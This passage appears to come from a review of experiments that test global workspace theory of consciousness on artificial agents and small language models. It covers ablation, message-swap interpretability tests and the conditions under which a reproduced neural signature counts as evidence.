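| Measure | Four slots | Two slots | Workspace off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with both reports correct | 99.5% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Decodability of the stimulus, above baseline | about 0.51 | about 0.51 | about −0.12 |
| Broadcast index | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0, by definition |
| Ignition sharpness | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |

Decodability is how well a simple classifier can recover a yes-or-no fact about the stimulus from the agent's internal activity when the agent cannot report it. The broadcast index measures how evenly each slot's contents resemble those of the other slots. Ignition sharpness is the steepest jump in the overall size of workspace activity.

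Of the four measures, only decodability shows the pattern that Phua describes as analogous to ignition, in which access markers stay similar at every non-zero capacity and collapse when the workspace is off. In five agents, decodability was about 0.51 at every capacity from one slot to four. The other three measures had already fallen substantially at two slots.

Even the flat stretch is not very surprising, because the agents reached the highest possible result with a single slot. The classifier scores 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance, and Phua subtracts its score on shuffled labels, which is about 0.5, so the result can't go above about 0.5. A notebook would produce the same pattern. Someone who writes down one yes-or-no answer can look it up whether the notebook has one page or four, but not without the notebook.

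The fall in the broadcast index also follows largely from its definition. For each slot,

index = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of the other slots),

where the shares describe how the slot's similarity divides among the others. With four equally similar slots, each share is 1/3, and the index is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67, almost exactly what Phua measured. With two slots, each has only one partner, whose share is 1, so the index is 0 whatever the agent is doing.

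### Why the collapse is not ignition

In workspace theory, contents compete for entry to the workspace, and one wins through ignition. These agents have no such competition, because a fixed rule fills the slots in order and overwrites the first one when all are full. Phua acknowledges that the design tests limited capacity and broadcast rather than competition for access, and does not claim to have located a critical point.

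The experiment is also the wrong test for ignition, which is a response to a small change in the stimulus. It removes some of the agent's hardware and keeps the stimulus the same. Dehaene and Naccache want to show faint pictures to a language model, which would vary the stimulus.

The agents could learn about the cues only through the workspace, so switching it off left them with nothing to report. Workspace theory predicts this collapse, but so does any theory on which a system needs information in order to use it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. The comparison agents don't help distinguish these theories, because they never received the cues and so chose the right action on only 16.1% and 15.2% of steps, close to the 14.3% expected from picking one of seven actions at random. A fair comparison would send the cues through an ordinary memory of the same size.

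Phua also followed the cue with distractors and compared the result with backward masking. With four slots, a trace of the cue survived four distractors, but with two slots it was gone by the second. The overwriting rule explains this, because the cue in the first slot cannot be overwritten until distractors have filled the others. In people, a single mask can hide the cue if it follows soon enough, so the agents do not reproduce the masking curve.

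The wiring of Phua's agents guaranteed another of the results, a dissociation between accuracy and confidence. Some agents had a self-model, a module that summarises the workspace and the agent's intended action and provides the only input to the agent's confidence ratings. When Phua removed it, accuracy barely changed (from 88.5% to 88.2%), but confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The score for telling them apart fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance. Phua compares this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. But the agents' action layers did not read the self-model, so removing it could not affect accuracy. Confidence had no other source of information, and Phua had trained the confidence output directly to predict whether the agent would be right.

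### Two results that went the other way

Interventions are more informative when their results can contradict what the experimenter expects. The perturbational complexity index measures the complexity of the human brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Researchers record the response at the scalp and compress it like a computer file, and a response that compresses poorly counts as complex. Awake people score higher than people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

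Phua adapted the index by injecting a pulse of noise into an agent and compressing the activity that followed. If the measure tracked how well a system integrates information, the workspace agent should have scored highest. It scored 0.33, compared with 0.78 for the recurrent agent and 0.84 for the feedforward one, which has no memory. Phua suggests that a shared workspace makes activity more repetitive because so many later computations depend on the same few numbers. The gap could also arise because both comparison agents were guessing, and failing agents may produce erratic activity that compresses badly.

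The index separates waking from sleep in people, but it ranks these agents in an order that makes little sense. Phua does not think this refutes the human index, which researchers designed for a brain with rich activity of its own. But a measure that works in people may not transfer to artificial agents, and a signature that accompanies access in people may likewise mean something else in a network.

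The other unexpected result is that agents with a self-model tolerated noise much better than the workspace agent. Noise only 4% of the size of the workspace signal cut the workspace agent's accuracy on reports from 100% to 75%, while agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even when the noise was half the size of the signal. They remained robust when Phua switched off the self-model and let the actions depend on the workspace directly, so the cause must lie somewhere else in how those agents were built or trained. Removing the self-model was a useful test because it could have confirmed the obvious explanation, that the self-model filters out noise.

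### Where is the football?

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) keeps the channel between modules open and changes what it carries. Suppose a network has two modules. The source stores who holds each object, and the receiver stores where each person is. When someone asks where the football is, the network answers correctly, but it fails if researchers cut the channel.

Two different computations fit these facts. In the first, which He and Wu call recombination, the source sends the name of the person who has the football, and the receiver looks up that person in its own memory. Workspace theory predicts that processes receiving a broadcast will work this way. In the second, relay, the source also has access to people's locations, so it sends the answer itself and the receiver only passes it on. Measuring accuracy cannot distinguish the two because both give correct answers,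 and ablating the channel cannot distinguish them because both need it.

To separate them, the researchers run the network on one input but replace the source's message with the one the source produced for another input, called the donor. Suppose that the original input places Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The donor gives the football to Bill instead and moves him to the kitchen. The table shows the answer to expect with this donor and with a more usual one that differs from the original only in who has the football.

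| What the receiver does with the message | Donor with Bill in the kitchen | Donor with Bill in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room | Room |
| Relays the answer it contains | Kitchen | Hospital |
| Looks up the person it names | Hospital | Hospital |

With the usual donor, the answer "hospital" shows that the message matters, but not which module worked out the answer. A donor that places Bill in the kitchen can show this too, because each computation then gives a different answer.

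He and Wu first tried the test on four small networks whose wiring determined where the answer was computed. In two of them, the part that produced the answer received only the source's message, so the source had to compute the answer. In the other two, the source sent information about the person and the receiver used its own records to find the answer. All four networks answered every question correctly with the channel on and did badly with it off. The test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases, 1,024 for each network, but four networks are a small sample however many questions each one answers.

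The main system, AFGW, is a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads who holds what and another reads who is where. The other two read nothing and only compete to write to the workspace. The model runs four rounds for each word it produces. In each round, the modules write messages, the messages compete, and every module receives a weighted mixture of them. The layer that produces words has no direct access to the workspace, so a broadcast can affect the answer only by changing what a receiving module computes. The researchers trained the model on final answers alone and never specified what the messages should contain.

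Four such models, once trained, correctly answered 98% of new questions that required both memories. Turning the workspace off reduced accuracy on these questions to between 21% and 27%, but reduced accuracy on questions that one module could answer alone by at most 2.3 percentage points. The best possible guesses from the receiver's memory would have been right about half of the time, so the models had come to depend on the workspace more than their design required.

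After the swap, the models gave the recombined answer ("hospital" in the example) in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. They gave the donor's answer in 1.0%. He and Wu also found that the message works by changing whose record the receiver looks up. A module searches its memory with a query, a list of numbers that selects a record. When they kept the swapped message but restored the receiver's original query, the original answer returned in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and installed only the altered query, the output was the same as after the full swap, again in 2,047 cases.

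### Equal scores from different computations

He and Wu then trained two models that differed only in their training data. In each model, the source could read both memories. For one model, the researchers scrambled the receiver's records during training, so that only the source could work out the answer. When tested with intact records, both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, but they failed without the workspace. The usual swap changed the answer to the donor's in every case in both models.

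With the more careful donor, the model trained on scrambled records relayed the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other model recombined in all 512. Four further models still relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, even though the receiver's records were scrambled in only a quarter of the training examples that required both memories.

A network may also have a workspace and hardly use it. He and Wu built a version in which one module could read everything and the output layer had access to the workspace. Two such models answered all 8,192 test questions correctly. On a subset of 2,048, cutting off the modules' input from the workspace left 2,017 answers correct, and replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed no answers. Someone checking these models against a list of parts would still find specialised modules, competition, limited capacity and broadcast.

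Ablation can also miss a workspace that is in use. The researchers gave two models a second route between the modules and switched the workspace off in half of their training examples, so the models learned to work without it. When the workspace was later switched off, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. Yet swapping a message shifted 76 and 134 answers to the recombined answer, while random noise of the same size shifted 3 and 2. Cooling one area of a brain could miss that area's role in the same way, because brains also have many parallel routes.

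### What use of a broadcast leaves open

These experiments show how a trained network uses what its workspace broadcasts. The 2005 workspace network could not be used to test this because it broadcasts nothing. He and Wu also trained a version in which one source feeds three receivers, which have information about people's locations, colours and access rights. Swapping a single message made all three receivers give their own recombined answers in 84% of 1,024 episodes, compared with 3% without the swap. This is close to the theory's idea of making one content available to many processes.

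But recombination does not need a workspace. When He and Wu replaced the broadcast with direct messages between modules, the swap still produced the recombined answer in 410 and 399 of 512 cases in two models. When they fixed the mixing weights so that nothing competed, swapping all of the source's messages worked as well as it did in the main models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model, they swapped a name that the model later had to look up in a table of locker codes, and recombined answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128. A shop's computer does something similar when it finds a customer's name in one file and the address in another. If networks recombine about as readily without a workspace as with one, recombination is hardly evidence for workspace theory over its rivals.

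It also does not show that the content is consciously accessed. Theorists who identify conscious access with entry into the workspace could reasonably treat use as a requirement, since a broadcast that no process uses would not make anything available, but they would still need the rest of the theory to conclude that access is conscious. He and Wu say researchers could test ignition, capacity limits, maintenance and report with the same logic, and they name the J-space as the natural next target.

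The results also don't show what causes the blink or masking. AFGW receives all its facts at once and clears its modules and workspace after each word, so an earlier target cannot interfere with a later one. But a similar swap could test a network that does show a blink. On a trial where the network misses T2, a modeller could replace the workspace's contents, just as T2 arrives, with those from a trial that had no T1. If the network then reports T2, the T1 content in the workspace was necessary for the miss. The modeller could also install T1's content on a trial without T1. If the network then misses T2, that content is sufficient for the miss. In a network that loses T2 because a burst of attention is unavailable, neither change should matter much unless it also affects the burst.

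### When a reproduced signature counts as evidence

The failures and successes of these experiments suggest four conditions. A reproduced signature is evidence that a mechanism underlies conscious access to the extent that:

1. nobody trained or tuned the network to show the signature;
2. matched networks without the mechanism do not show it;
3. removing the mechanism abolishes the signature and leaves other abilities largely intact;
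4. the mechanism yields a new prediction that experiments confirm in people.

The first condition excludes Phua's confidence ratings, because training targeted them directly. AFGW's recombination meets the condition, because the training data fixed only the answers. Many models fall in between, because someone chose their settings by hand after looking at the human curve. Their designers could make the match more persuasive by reporting how many settings they tried and how many produced the signature.

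Matched controls show how likely the signature is without the mechanism. The controls must have the same information and training as the network being tested, and be similar in size. Phua's comparison agents don't have the same information, while He and Wu's two models differ in only one respect. The dip in the attentional blink is weak evidence for a workspace, because several networks without one also produce it.

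Selective removal is the easiest condition to satisfy by accident. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip from an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the others stopped only one game, although no transistor is dedicated to a particular game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding, and a game happens to need some that the others do not. Jonas and Kording call the single-game result "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

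Removing part of a network could mislead even if it abolishes the attentional blink and spares everything else, because the missing part might do something general that the blink task happens to need. Testing more tasks helps, as does removing other parts of the same size for comparison. Where the theory specifies what the part should contain, swapping its contents is better still, because this tests what the part contains as well as whether it is needed.

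Together, the first three conditions show that a mechanism causes a signature in the network, but a network could meet them and still work differently from a brain. Only the fourth condition concerns people. Albantakis thinks small models can help by showing what to look for in people. She gives the example of a prediction from integrated information theory, which researchers were testing when she wrote, that neurons that are silent but still connected may contribute to experience.

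Among the models of the blink, ST2 has the best record on this condition because it correctly predicted the loss of lag-1 sparing. The 40-area model's receptor prediction is a weaker success because human studies had already suggested the same result. Neither prediction was about conscious access as such, so to use the fourth condition, a workspace theorist needs a prediction that follows from broadcast and that a model like ST2 would get wrong.
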